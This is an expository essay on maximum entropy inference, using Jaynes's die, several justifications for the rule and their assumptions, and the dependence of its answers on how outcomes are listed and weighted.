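# Maximum entropy inference and the assumptions it carries

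## What the maximum entropy rule says and how it is computed

The maximum entropy rule is a method for choosing a probability distribution when the available facts are too few to determine one. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with the facts. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in work on communication. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the rule in 1957. Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student, and later argued that Shannon's formula and the entropy of thermodynamics follow from the same logic. People have since used the rule outside physics to model language, map where species live, and infer what an agent wants from its behaviour.

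### Jaynes's die

Jaynes's best-known illustration comes from 1962 lectures at Brandeis University, quoted in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014). Someone tosses a die a very large number of times and reports only the average number of spots, which is 4.5 rather than the 3.5 expected of a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

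The answer has to be a probability distribution, meaning six non-negative numbers p₁ to p₆ that sum to 1. The expected number of spots is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ + 6p₆. Jaynes set this equal to the observed average of 4.5, which gives a constraint, a condition that the distribution must meet. That step needs its own defence. Two equations cannot determine six unknowns, and infinitely many distributions have an average of 4.5.

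Shannon's entropy ranks them. An outcome of probability p has a surprise of −log p, small for a likely outcome and large for an unlikely one. The entropy of a distribution is its average surprise:

H(p) = −Σ pₙ log pₙ

With natural logarithms, the entropy of a die is 0 when one face is certain and log 6, about 1.792, when all six are equally likely. An impossible face contributes nothing. Here are four distributions with an average of 4.5:

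| Die | Probabilities of faces 1 to 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Only fours and fives | 0, 0, 0, .5, .5, 0 | 0.693 |
| Only ones and sixes | .3, 0, 0, 0, 0, .7 | 0.611 |
| Straight-line die | .024, .081, .138, .195, .252, .310 | 1.595 |
| Maximum entropy | .054, .079, .114, .165, .240, .347 | 1.614 |

The first two would be very odd dice, but both match the reported average. On the straight-line die, the probability rises by the same amount from each face to the next. Its entropy is within 0.02 of the maximum, but it gives a one less than half the probability that the maximum entropy distribution does. So two distributions can have nearly equal entropy and still give a particular outcome very different probabilities.

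A related quantity, relative entropy, compares two distributions. Statisticians also call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. If q gives every face 1/6, then D(p‖q) equals log 6 − H(p), so the distribution with the highest entropy also departs least from equal probabilities. For the die, the departure is 1.792 − 1.614 = 0.178. Uffink notes in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995) that later work generalised Jaynes's rule to minimising relative entropy to some starting weighting of the outcomes, the reference measure, which need not be uniform.

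If no average is reported, the only condition is that the probabilities sum to 1, and the entropy is highest when each face gets 1/6. This is also the result of the much older principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to prefer one. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, trace that principle through Laplace and Keynes, and describe Jaynes's rule as its refinement and generalisation. The two agree wherever the older principle applies. It doesn't apply when the average is 4.5, because that average is a reason to favour the high faces and the principle doesn't specify by how much.

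### Finding the maximum

The standard tool for maximising a quantity under side conditions is the method of Lagrange multipliers. One adds to the entropy a term for each condition, multiplied by a number still to be found:

L = −Σ pₙ log pₙ + λ₀(Σ pₙ − 1) + λ(Σ n pₙ − 4.5)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each pₙ is zero. That gives

−log pₙ − 1 + λ₀ + λn = 0

and therefore pₙ = exp(λ₀ − 1) · exp(λn). The first factor is the same for every face, and it only makes the probabilities sum to 1. One can replace it by dividing by the sum Z(λ) = Σ exp(λn), which physicists call the partition function:

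pₙ = exp(λn) / Z(λ)

This is the exponential form. The six unknowns have shrunk to one, the multiplier λ, and the constraint on the average fixes it. No neat formula gives λ for the die, but the average climbs steadily as λ grows, from near 1 when λ is very negative to near 6 when it is very large, so trial and error is enough. At λ = 0 the average is 3.5. At 0.25 it is 4.20, at 0.5 it is 4.77, and at about 0.371 it reaches 4.5. Each face is then exp(0.371), or about 1.45, times as likely as the face below it. The probabilities are .054, .079, .114, .165, .240 and .347, as in van Enk's table. (Van Enk writes the exponent with a minus sign, which flips the sign of λ and changes nothing else.)

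If the reported average had been 3.5, λ would be zero and every face would get probability 1/6. Equal probabilities already give that average, so the constraint would not change the answer.

Setting derivatives to zero finds only a candidate for the maximum, and a short argument completes the job. Let p be the exponential solution and q any other distribution with an average of 4.5. Since −log pₙ equals log Z − λn, its average depends only on the average number of spots, and comes to log Z − 4.5λ under p and q alike. Under p, that number is H(p). Under q, it is H(q) + D(q‖p). So

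H(p) − H(q) = D(q‖p)

and the right-hand side is positive unless q and p are the same. The die with only fours and fives falls short of the maximum by 0.921, which is exactly its relative entropy to the solution. Grünwald, in lecture slides from CWI, the Dutch research centre for mathematics and computer science, calls an argument of this type strange but correct, since it begins by assuming the answer.

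Nothing here depends on dice. The number of spots is one example of a feature, meaning any function of the outcomes whose expected value one constrains. With several features f₁, f₂ and so on, Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gives the solution as

p(x) = exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …) / Z

with one multiplier for each constraint. If the outcomes start with unequal weights μ(x), the exponential gets μ(x) as an extra factor, as in Doyle's note for Dartmouth, *Why maximize entropy?*. Many textbook distributions turn out to be special cases. When the feature is energy, the formula is the one physicists had long used for a system at a given temperature, and the multiplier corresponds to the inverse of the temperature. For a quantity that can take any positive value, fixing the mean gives the exponential distribution. For a quantity that can take any value at all, fixing the mean and the variance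 gives the normal curve.

Jaynes considers an impurity atom that can sit at any of a row of sites in a crystal. X-ray measurements of many earlier instances show that cos(kx) averaged 0.3, a moderate preference for sites where it is positive. The multiplier is then 0.63, which makes the most favoured sites about three and a half times as likely as the least favoured. Jaynes uses the resulting distribution to predict the average of sin²(kx), on which the reflection of neutrons depends. Because the constraint is weak, the prediction is 0.48, close to the 0.50 that equal probabilities would give. If cos(kx) had averaged 0.95, the prediction would have been 0.09.

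The rule also requires information that Jaynes calls testable, meaning that for any proposed distribution, one can determine unambiguously whether the distribution agrees with it. "The quantity is below 6" is testable. Jaynes's example of untestable information is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100. This may well be evidence if Jones is a sound judge, but no one knows how to turn it into a constraint.

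### What "noncommittal" can mean

Shackel and Rowbottom quote Jaynes, who recommended the rule in 1957 and called the resulting distribution "maximally non-committal with regard to missing information" and "the most unbiased representation of our knowledge". In their account, both phrases rest on the idea that bias is a kind of unwarranted certainty, so the least biased distribution must be the most uncertain one. Caticha, in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008), bases the rule on intellectual honesty, which requires that one not assume information one does not have.

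This can be read modestly or ambitiously. The modest reading claims only that maximising entropy adds nothing to the outcomes, starting weights and constraints the user has already fixed. In one precise sense that is a theorem. Every other distribution that meets the constraints has lower entropy, by exactly its relative entropy to the solution. Someone who prefers the straight-line die has made a further commitment, though a small one (0.018 on this scale), and needs to justify it. But the theorem matters only if entropy is the right measure of uncertainty. Caticha calls this the weak point of the justification and asks how sure anyone can be that entropy is the unique measure.

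The mathematics does not show that the whole inference, from data to probabilities, is free of assumptions. Shalizi mentions a trick that illustrates the problem in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), a sharply critical account of the rule as a general method of statistics. For any distribution f, constraining the expected value of log f to the right value makes f itself the maximum entropy solution. For the straight-line die, that value is −1.595, and the straight-line die then has as good a claim to be "maximally non-committal" as the earlier exponential solution. A defender can fairly reply that nobody would pick such a feature without already having f in mind, but that reply is about which features are reasonable, and entropy has no bearing on that question.

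Ordinary constraints also lead to definite claims about the world. Suppose a traveller gives rain tomorrow a probability of .3 and a rail strike .5, and knows nothing about any connection between them. The maximum entropy distribution makes them independent, so the probability of both is .15. Grünwald counts this among the rule's good properties, and independence is often a good starting point. But the rule has replaced the traveller's ignorance about a connection with the assumption that there is none.

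Jaynes's own position seems closer to the modest reading, at least by 1968. In a paper from that year, Jaynes does call the rule "impersonal" and insists that two people with the same prior information should assign the same probabilities. But this only requires users to agree with each other, and they could agree on something false. Jaynes also concedes in the paper that the rule has shortcomings and is not a complete solution, and adds a second principle, based on symmetry, to handle continuous quantities. Grünwald says more bluntly that the die's true distribution could be half fours and half fives, so the maximum entropy answer is at best "a first rather wild guess".

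### From dice to agents

The rule's second use is to infer what an agent wants. For a taxi driver crossing a city, each junction is a state and each turn is an action. The transition probability P(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, which is below 1 if a closed road might force a detour. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions, in this case a route. The reward is a number for how much the agent values each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now is worth 8.1 now. Ordinary planning looks for a good policy given known rewards, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from observed behaviour. An observer might record the average time and tolls of the driver's routes, treat those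 averages as constraints, and look for the most uncertain behaviour that matches them. Under suitable assumptions, the multipliers are also the weights in the driver's reward, so a strongly negative multiplier on tolls means the driver strongly prefers to avoid them.

Whether the subject is a die or a driver, the calculation is the easy part. Around it the user has to decide:

1. why to maximise entropy at all, as opposed to some other quantity;
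2. which outcomes to distinguish, and what weights they start with;
3. which features to constrain, and at what values;
4. what to do when new evidence arrives, since maximising again and Bayesian conditioning can give different answers;
5. whether some of the variables cause others, and if so in what order to maximise;
6. when the outcomes are sequences of actions, how to allow for the fact that an agent can respond only to what has already happened;
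7. which features and actions to include when inferring a reward, and what behavioural model (the assumed link between an agent's rewards and its actions) to rely on;
8. how to act on the distribution once it is in hand;
9. how to test it against data.

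## Why maximise entropy: three justifications and what each assumes

Many distributions have an average of 4.5, and the straight-line die's entropy is only 0.018 below the maximum. Defenders of the rule have to explain why entropy is the right quantity to measure and why a difference of 0.018 should matter. They have mainly offered three justifications. Some count the sequences of tosses that would produce each distribution, some list consistency conditions that they believe only entropy can meet, and some treat the distribution as a forecast and choose the one with the smallest worst-case loss.

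### Counting sequences

Suppose five tosses of a die add up to 19. In *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, Korbel (2026) compares several ways this can happen. A 6, a 5, a 4, a 3 and a 1 can come up in 120 orders. A 6, a 5, a 4 and two 2s can come up in 60, since swapping the two 2s makes no difference. Four 4s and a 3 can come up in only 5. If every sequence of tosses is equally likely, the first combination is 24 times as probable as the last, though both have an average of 3.8.

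In general, if n tosses include n₁ ones, n₂ twos and so on, the number of possible orders is the multinomial count

W = n! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!)

For large x, Stirling's approximation replaces log x! with x log x − x. Applying it to each factorial, and using the fact that the counts add up to n, gives

log W ≈ n log n − Σ nₖ log nₖ

If we write pₖ for the frequency nₖ/n, the right-hand side becomes −n Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is nH(p). Entropy is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of sequences, divided by the number of tosses n. We don't have to assume that −Σ p log p is a good measure of uncertainty, because the formula follows from the counting.

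Graham Wallis suggested this route to Jaynes in 1962, without mentioning tosses. In his version, the total probability of 1 is divided into a great many tiny equal pieces, and someone blindfolded throws them into six boxes of equal size, one for each face. If the resulting distribution fails the constraint, they empty the boxes and start again. The distribution most likely to emerge is the one with the largest W, and therefore the highest entropy. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, retells the argument with repeated draws instead of pieces of probability.

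The number of sequences with given frequencies is roughly exp(nH), where n is the number of tosses and H is the entropy of the frequencies, so even a small difference in entropy produces a large ratio when n is large. Sequences with the maximum entropy frequencies outnumber those with the straight-line frequencies by a factor of about exp(0.018n), which is about 6 for 100 tosses and nearly 90 million for 1,000.

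Jaynes's *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1989, a reprint of a 1979 paper) turned this into a theorem about all the sequences that meet the constraints, not only the most common kind. Let ΔH be the amount by which the entropy of a sequence's frequencies falls short of the maximum. For a large number of tosses N, 2NΔH follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of outcomes minus the number of constraints minus 1, which is 4 for the die. Among sequences of 1,000 tosses that average 4.5, about 95% have frequencies with an entropy between 1.609 and 1.614, and only about two in ten million fall at least as far short of the maximum as the straight-line die. The concentration is much weaker for 100 tosses, where about 45% of the sequences fall at least that far short.

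The concentration is in the number of sequences. It carries over to probability only if all sequences are equally likely, which requires a fair die and independent tosses. Janzing makes this assumption explicit as a prior that gives every sequence the same probability, and concludes that the maximum entropy rule then follows from the principle of insufficient reason applied to whole sequences.

The answer depends on the probabilities assumed for the faces. Suppose the die shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. Its expected number of spots is already 4.5, so a report of 4.5 is unsurprising, and in nearly all long sequences the frequency of a six is close to .5, whereas the maximum entropy answer is .347. Korbel gives the general result that, with unequal weights, the frequencies concentrate where relative entropy to those weights is smallest.

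One could give equal weight to the sets of counts instead of the sequences. Five tosses of a die have 7,776 possible sequences but only 252 possible sets of counts. Someone who considers every possible bias of the die equally plausible has to give all 252 sets the same probability, and the 24-to-1 advantage in Korbel's example then disappears.

For Jaynes's die, the assumption of equal weights is hard to reconcile with the evidence. A fair die has less than a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of averaging 4.5 or more over 1,000 tosses, so anyone told of such an average would conclude that the die was loaded.

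The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has objected that a result about the long run does not justify a prediction about a single case. Given the average of 4.5, the counting argument does make the probability of a six close to .347 for a toss picked at random from the 1,000 already made. But Jaynes asked about the next toss. If all sequences of 1,001 tosses are equally likely, the last toss is independent of the others, and the probability of a six is still 1/6. Using .347 for the next toss requires believing that past tosses are a guide to future ones, and giving all sequences equal weight rules out that belief.

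Wallis's version avoids this problem because the pieces of probability are not tosses. But it is less clear why a forecaster should care what blindfold throwing would produce, and the boxes still have to be equal in size. Counting is most persuasive where there are separate reasons for equal weights, as physicists think there are for the microscopic arrangements of a gas. Even in physics, the multinomial count doesn't always apply. Korbel's chapter describes systems with strong correlations or a dependence on history, for which the logarithm of the correct count is an entropy other than Shannon's.

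### Conditions that any method should meet

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson took a different approach. They asked what conditions a method for turning constraints into a distribution ought to satisfy, whatever quantity it maximises. In plain words, the conditions are:

- **Uniqueness:** the method gives one answer.
- **Permutation invariance:** renaming the outcomes renames their probabilities and changes nothing else.
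- **Subset independence:** if one piece of information concerns only the odd faces and another only the even faces, it makes no difference whether one works out the probabilities within each group separately or all at once.
- **System independence:** if one has separate information about two separate dice, it makes no difference whether one treats the dice separately or together.

Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, add a fifth condition, that the method should give equal probabilities when there is no information. Subset independence roughly limits the quantity being maximised to a sum with one term for each outcome, and system independence then makes that term −p log p. Shore and Johnson concluded that a method meets the conditions only if it ranks distributions as entropy does. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that a single principle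 of common sense is also enough to characterise the rule, though in a setting Paris admits is rather narrow.

An argument of this kind is attractive because it needs no repeated tosses and no assumption about which sequences are likely. It is only as good as its conditions, however, and Uffink's 1995 paper is largely an attack on them. Uffink argues that the uniqueness proofs either contain flaws or rest on assumptions much stronger than consistency requires. Keeping only the conditions that seem reasonable, Uffink obtains a whole family of rules, each of which maximises

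U_q(p) = (Σ pₖ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for some positive number q. One can think of U_q as an effective number of outcomes. For six equally likely faces it is 6, whatever the value of q. As q approaches 1 it becomes exp(H), and maximising it is the ordinary maximum entropy rule. A larger q gives more influence to the likely outcomes and a smaller q to the unlikely ones.

Two well-known alternatives to Shannon's entropy belong to this family. Rényi entropy is the logarithm of U_q, and Tsallis entropy is (Σ pₖ^q − 1)/(1 − q). Both increase with U_q, so maximising either one gives the same distribution for a given q and the same constraints.

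With q = 2, maximising U_q means making the sum of the squared probabilities as small as possible. For an average of 4.5, the solution is the straight-line die. Each die is the most uncertain one by its own measure:

| Die | Effective number of faces, q = 1 | Effective number of faces, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 5.02 | 4.39 |
| Straight-line die | 4.93 | 4.47 |

The straight-line die is therefore a serious alternative, so choosing Shannon's entropy (q = 1) needs a justification. The usual one is system independence.

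### Is independence a matter of consistency?

Ferro and colleagues distinguish two versions of the condition. The weak version requires the probabilities for each system to be the same whether the systems are treated jointly or separately. The strong version also requires the joint distribution to be a product, so that the systems are independent whenever the information about them is separate. Ferro and colleagues say that Shore and Johnson's proof used the strong version, which only q = 1 satisfies.

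If the traveller's probability of rain stays at .3 but the probability of a rail strike falls to .2, maximising Shannon's entropy again makes the two independent, so the probability of both is .06. This holds generally because the Shannon entropy of a pair never exceeds the sum of the two separate entropies, and equals it only under independence. The property fails with q = 2, where maximising entropy means minimising the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum is .394 under independence but reaches its minimum, .380, when rain and a strike never coincide. A traveller using q = 2 would therefore conclude that having both is impossible, despite knowing nothing about any connection between them.

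As Korbel recounts the debate, Steve Pressé and collaborators argued on similar grounds that the alternative entropies introduce biases that the data do not warrant. Constantino Tsallis, after whom one of these entropies is named, replied that their reading of the condition may not suit systems whose parts are strongly correlated. Korbel and Jizba (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, then argued that the original conditions admit a much wider class of entropies than people had thought, and gave examples from quantum physics and high-energy proton collisions.

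The disagreement has continued. *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences* (Sakthivadivel, 2025) repeats the charge of spurious correlations and warns that they create a false sense of certainty. It also contains a theorem that, given unlimited samples, the maximum entropy method is optimal if and only if one measures the error of an inferred distribution by relative entropy. This won't persuade someone who doubts that relative entropy is the right measure. On the other side, Ferro and colleagues point out that having no information about an interaction differs from knowing that there is none. Korbel's 2026 chapter likewise treats the product form as extra information, which one should not impose when one knows only about the separate systems.

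Ferro and colleagues also connect the strong version to a property that can be checked, which is how fast the effective number of configurations grows with the size of the system. If the joint distribution is always a product, the number for a combined system is the number for one part times the number for the other, so it must grow exponentially. In some systems it doesn't. Korbel describes coins that can also stick together in groups, where the number of arrangements grows faster than exponentially, and a random walk that moves less and less often as it ages, where the number of possible paths grows slower than exponentially. For such systems, the assumption of independence would be false, and an appeal to consistency could not justify it. Ferro and colleagues recommend another value of q in these cases.

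That seems right as a criticism of the strong condition, but it is a weaker argument for the alternatives. The distribution with q = 2 also contains a definite connection between rain and strikes, for which the traveller has no evidence. Someone who wants to stay uncommitted about the correlation should report the whole range of joint distributions, in which the probability of both runs from 0 to .2. If they have to name a single distribution, independence is at least a familiar default that is easy to state and test.

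Read literally, Ferro and colleagues' claim that every member of Uffink's family satisfies the weak condition is too broad. Take two dice, each with a reported average of 4.5, and let q = 2. Treated separately, each die has the straight-line distribution, with a probability of .024 for a one. Treated together, with the two averages as the only constraints, each has a probability of .040 for a one. The answers agree only if one adds the independence of the dice as a constraint, because the effective numbers of independent systems multiply. With q = 1, they agree without this added constraint.

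Anyone who finds the weak condition compelling as worded therefore has a reason to prefer Shannon's entropy, at least over q = 2. A critic can reply that if the dice might be connected, information about one could legitimately affect beliefs about the other. Both positions depend on what we assume about connections the problem doesn't mention, and that assumption is closer to a modelling decision than to a requirement of logic. Korbel concludes that the structure of the system should guide the choice of entropy.

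### Guarding against the worst case

A third argument treats the distribution as a forecast and is based on how badly the forecaster could do, rather than on what entropy measures.

Under log loss, a forecaster who gave probability q to what happened pays −log q. If the true distribution is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is

−Σ pₖ log qₖ = H(p) + D(p‖q)

A forecaster who knew p would announce it and expect a loss of H(p). Jaynes's forecaster knows only that p is one of the distributions with an average of 4.5. One cautious policy, which decision theorists call minimax, is to choose the forecast that minimises the largest expected loss over all these distributions.

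By the minimax theorem for log loss, the minimax forecast is the member of the set with the highest entropy, and its worst-case loss equals that entropy. This holds under very general conditions if the set is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). Flemming Topsøe described the connection in 1979. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extended it to other losses and gave a short proof for the case where the constraints fix averages.

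In the die example, let p* be the maximum entropy distribution. −log p* has the same average under every die in the set, which is how we proved earlier that p* has the maximum entropy. So a forecaster who uses p* has an expected loss of 1.614 whichever die is the true one. Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast with this property an equaliser.

Now consider any other forecast q. The true die might be p* itself, and the expected loss would then be H(p*) + D(p*‖q), which is more than 1.614. So every other forecast has a worse worst case. The forecaster was free to announce any distribution at all, including one whose average is not 4.5, and the best choice still turns out to lie inside the set. Here are three forecasts against two of the odd dice from the previous section:

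| Forecast | Loss if only fours and fives come up | Loss if only ones and sixes come up | Worst loss over all dice averaging 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 |
| Straight-line die | 1.505 | 1.942 | 1.942 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |

The straight-line forecast does better against some dice and worse against others. Equal probabilities also have a constant loss, but it is higher than the maximum entropy forecast's, so a constant loss is not enough.

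Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, translates log loss into money. A gambler bets on the die repeatedly, splitting all their capital among the six faces each time, and a winning bet returns six times the stake. If the gambler splits the capital according to the maximum entropy probabilities, it has a long-run growth rate of log 6 − 1.614 = 0.178 per round, or about 20%, whichever of the possible dice is in use. A gambler who follows the straight-line die could lose about 14% per round, if only ones and sixes come up. Unequal odds in this game correspond to an unequal reference measure, so the starting weights here are set by the odds and need not represent anyone's beliefs.

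Grünwald suggests thinking of the maximum entropy distribution as a strategy for a particular game, which can be "wrong yet useful", rather than as a guess at the truth. The counting argument leaves it unclear why .347 should apply to the next toss, but under the game interpretation the forecaster can use .347 without believing that the die has that probability of showing a six. The forecaster must still assume the constraint that the next toss has an expected value of 4.5.

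Grünwald and Dawid decline to recommend either maximum entropy or minimax. They note that minimax methods have problems and that their result does not resolve maximum entropy's conflict with Bayesian updating. The minimax guarantee also ignores plausibility, so a die that shows only ones and sixes counts as much as any other. A forecaster who thinks such dice are absurd may prefer to predict ordinary dice better.

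The best forecast also depends on whether one minimises the worst-case loss or the worst-case regret, which is the excess over what someone who knew the true die would have lost. For the maximum entropy forecast, regret is largest when the die shows only ones and fives, with probabilities 1/8 and 7/8. Someone who knew these probabilities would expect to lose only 0.377, so the regret is 1.237. Shifting the forecast slightly towards ones and fives would reduce this regret. Minimising the worst-case regret therefore leads to a different forecast, even with the same logarithmic loss and the same set of dice.

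The answer also depends on the loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss has its own entropy, which is the smallest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the true distribution. The Brier score penalises a forecast by its squared distance from what happened, and its entropy is 1 − Σp². Maximising this again gives the die whose probabilities lie on a straight line. Minimax reasoning therefore justifies Shannon's entropy for someone who faces log loss, such as a gambler who reinvests or an engineer who compresses data. A forecaster who faces a different loss may need another distribution.

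The theorem also requires the set to be convex. In an example due to Grünwald, a coin's probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.95, and nothing in between. The entropies are 0.325 and 0.199, so the maximum entropy rule selects 0.1. But someone who announces 0.1 when the truth is 0.95 has an expected loss of 2.19. Announcing 0.5 limits the expected loss to 0.693 in both cases. No other forecast has a lower worst case, so 0.5 is the minimax answer even though the forecaster knows it is false.

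If we also allow every probability between 0.1 and 0.95, perhaps because the coin might come from a mixed batch, the set becomes convex and both methods give 0.5. Constraints on averages never cause this difficulty, because a mixture of two dice that each average 4.5 also averages 4.5. The difficulty arises when we know only a short list of rival hypotheses, which is common in science.

The three justifications support different senses of "neutral", but none shows that the whole inference is free of assumptions. The counting argument shows that maximising entropy adds no further assumption once the user has made all sequences equally likely, since it only finds the frequencies that most of them share. The axioms support the same conclusion if one accepts that treating unmentioned connections as absent adds nothing. The minimax theorem supports neutrality between the distributions that the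 constraints allow, because the forecaster expects the same log loss under each of them. The forecaster can value that guarantee without thinking any one distribution more likely to be true.

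## Choosing the outcomes and their starting weights

Entropy has one term for each outcome, so the user has to list the outcomes before maximising it. Grünwald shows how much the result can depend on the list, using two observers of a quantity that equals 1, 2 or 3. Mr X can distinguish all three values. With no other information, he maximises entropy and gives each value a probability of 1/3. Mrs Y can tell only whether the quantity is 1, so she lists two outcomes, "1" and "2 or 3", and maximising entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. They disagree about the probability of a 1, although neither has any evidence about it.

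The same thing can happen to one person who merely changes vocabulary, which challenges the view that it is harmless because the observers face different experiments. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, imagine someone who knows nothing about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only term, its probability is 1/2. Now suppose the terms are "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them applies. Three terms that can each be true or false make eight combinations, seven of which are colourful, so the probability rises to 7/8. If an object can have at most one of the colours, there are four possibilities and the probability is 3/4. Getting different answers from equivalent descriptions of a situation is called representation dependence.

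### A die with fourteen cases

Neither example contains any real information, but adding a constraint doesn't always settle the matter. Seidenfeld showed this with a version of Jaynes's die in which the average number of spots is 55/14, or about 3.93. If the outcomes are the six faces, the solution has the usual exponential form, and each face is about 1.16 times as likely as the face with one fewer spot.

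Now suppose that one also distinguishes some further detail of each toss, so that a single face can cover several cases. There are fourteen cases in all, divided among the faces as in the first row of this table:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability, six outcomes | .111 | .129 | .150 | .174 | .202 | .234 |
| Probability, fourteen outcomes | .071 | .143 | .214 | .143 | .214 | .214 |

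If all fourteen cases are equally likely, the average number of spots is

(1×1 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 2×4 + 3×5 + 3×6) / 14 = 55/14

which is exactly the reported average. Equal probabilities therefore meet the constraint, and nothing has higher entropy than equal probabilities. Each case gets 1/14, and adding up the cases for each face gives the last row. A three is now more likely than a four, whereas with six outcomes it was less likely. Each solution has the higher entropy on its own list, by 0.025 in both cases. That is more than the straight-line die's shortfall of 0.018.

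Seidenfeld's choice of 55/14 makes the arithmetic neat, but the disagreement doesn't depend on it. With Jaynes's average of 4.5, the fourteen cases give the faces probabilities of .032, .083, .159, .135, .259 and .331, so a three is again more likely than a four. In general, if face n covers cₙ cases, its probability is

pₙ = cₙ exp(λn) / Z

The average determines the multiplier λ but doesn't affect the cₙ. For example, the exponentials cancel in the ratio p₃p₅/p₄² because 3 + 5 = 4 + 4, so the ratio is 1 with six outcomes and 9/4 with fourteen, whatever the average. Tossing the die a million more times would make the average more precise but would not remove this disagreement. Removing it would require enough other constraints to determine the probabilities of all six faces, and maximizing entropy would then be unnecessary.

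Halpern and Koller give a simpler example with a constraint, in which someone learns only that half of all birds fly. If the terms are "bird" and "flies", there are four combinations. Equal probabilities satisfy the constraint, and the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. If the terms are "bird" and "flying bird", there are three possibilities, because a flying bird must be a bird. Equal probabilities still satisfy the constraint, but the probability of a bird is now 2/3. A similar problem affects reward inference, where listing the same action twice can change the result.

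### Continuous quantities

Unlike a die, a length has no obvious list of outcomes, because one can divide it as finely as one likes. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nothing else is known about their size. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have a side below 1 cm. These cubes have volumes below 1 cm³, and the largest possible volume is 8 cm³, so if all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth of the cubes are that small.

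The usual measure of uncertainty for a continuous quantity, which Shannon also proposed, replaces the sum with an integral:

h = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is a density, meaning probability per unit of x, and it changes when the unit changes. The last tenth of a centimetre of side length covers more than 1 cm³ of volume, while the first covers a thousandth. Probability that is spread evenly over side lengths is therefore bunched up at small volumes. The entropies change accordingly:

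| Distribution | Probability of a side below 1 cm | Entropy, measured by side | Entropy, measured by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in side | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1.178 |
| Uniform in volume | 1/8 | 0.261 | 2.079 |

Again, each distribution is the most uncertain on its own scale. Shackel and Rowbottom add that the integral is one of several definitions of entropy used for continuous quantities, and that none is simply the limit of the discrete formula.

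Adding a constraint doesn't stop the answer from depending on the starting weights either. Suppose the cubes' sides have no upper limit but average 1 cm. If equal ranges of side length start with equal weight, the maximum entropy distribution of side lengths is exponential, and 28% of cubes have a side shorter than a third of a centimetre. If equal ranges of volume start with equal weight, the density of side lengths is proportional to x² exp(−3x), and only 8% of cubes have a side that short.

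### Moving the assumption into the reference measure

If the user supplies a reference measure μ and minimises relative entropy to it, the answer no longer depends on the list of outcomes. Changing the variable from side to volume multiplies the densities p and μ by the same factor at each point, so their ratio doesn't change, and neither does the solution. If Mrs Y gives "2 or 3" twice the weight of "1", the rule gives a 1 the probability 1/3, in agreement with Mr X. Likewise, six faces with weights of 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 give the same answer as the fourteen cases.

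Grünwald proves this in general. If two lists of outcomes can both express the constraint and their weights are consistent with each other, maximum entropy gives the same answer on both for any quantity that both can express. In the betting game from the previous section, the weights correspond to the odds. A gambler who can no longer buy separate tickets on 2 and 3 can buy one on "2 or 3" at a price that leaves the game essentially the same.

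The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Grünwald also points out that any set of weights that are whole numbers or fractions is equivalent to equal weights on some finer list, so choosing the weights and choosing the outcomes are the same decision. Halpern and Koller show that the ordinary rule, with equal weights, gives the same answers after a change of list exactly when equal weights on the old list correspond to equal weights on the new one. Splitting every face of the die into three cases therefore leaves the answers unchanged, while Seidenfeld's uneven split can change them.

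The arbitrary choice is therefore now the measure rather than the list of outcomes. This is an improvement, because a stated measure is open to criticism, whereas a list of outcomes can look like mere notation. But it doesn't help someone who has no measure. Shackel and Rowbottom make this objection to relative entropy, which selects the distribution nearest to a given starting point. They have no starting point, so defenders of the rule need some way to find one.

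### Physical symmetry

Grünwald replies that even if a die may be loaded, its symmetry gives no reason to distinguish between the faces beforehand, so it is natural to list one outcome for each face and weight them equally. He regards representation dependence as a problem only where no natural list or measure exists. This seems a good answer to Seidenfeld's example as it stands. One can turn a cube so that any face takes the place of any other, and nothing about a cube suggests giving a three one and a half times the weight of a four. Someone who prefers the fourteen cases should have to explain why they are equally likely.

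However, the reply relies on knowledge of the object. Physical symmetry or causal relationships between variables can favour one list of outcomes over another, but the statement "the quantity is 1, 2 or 3" gives no information about either.

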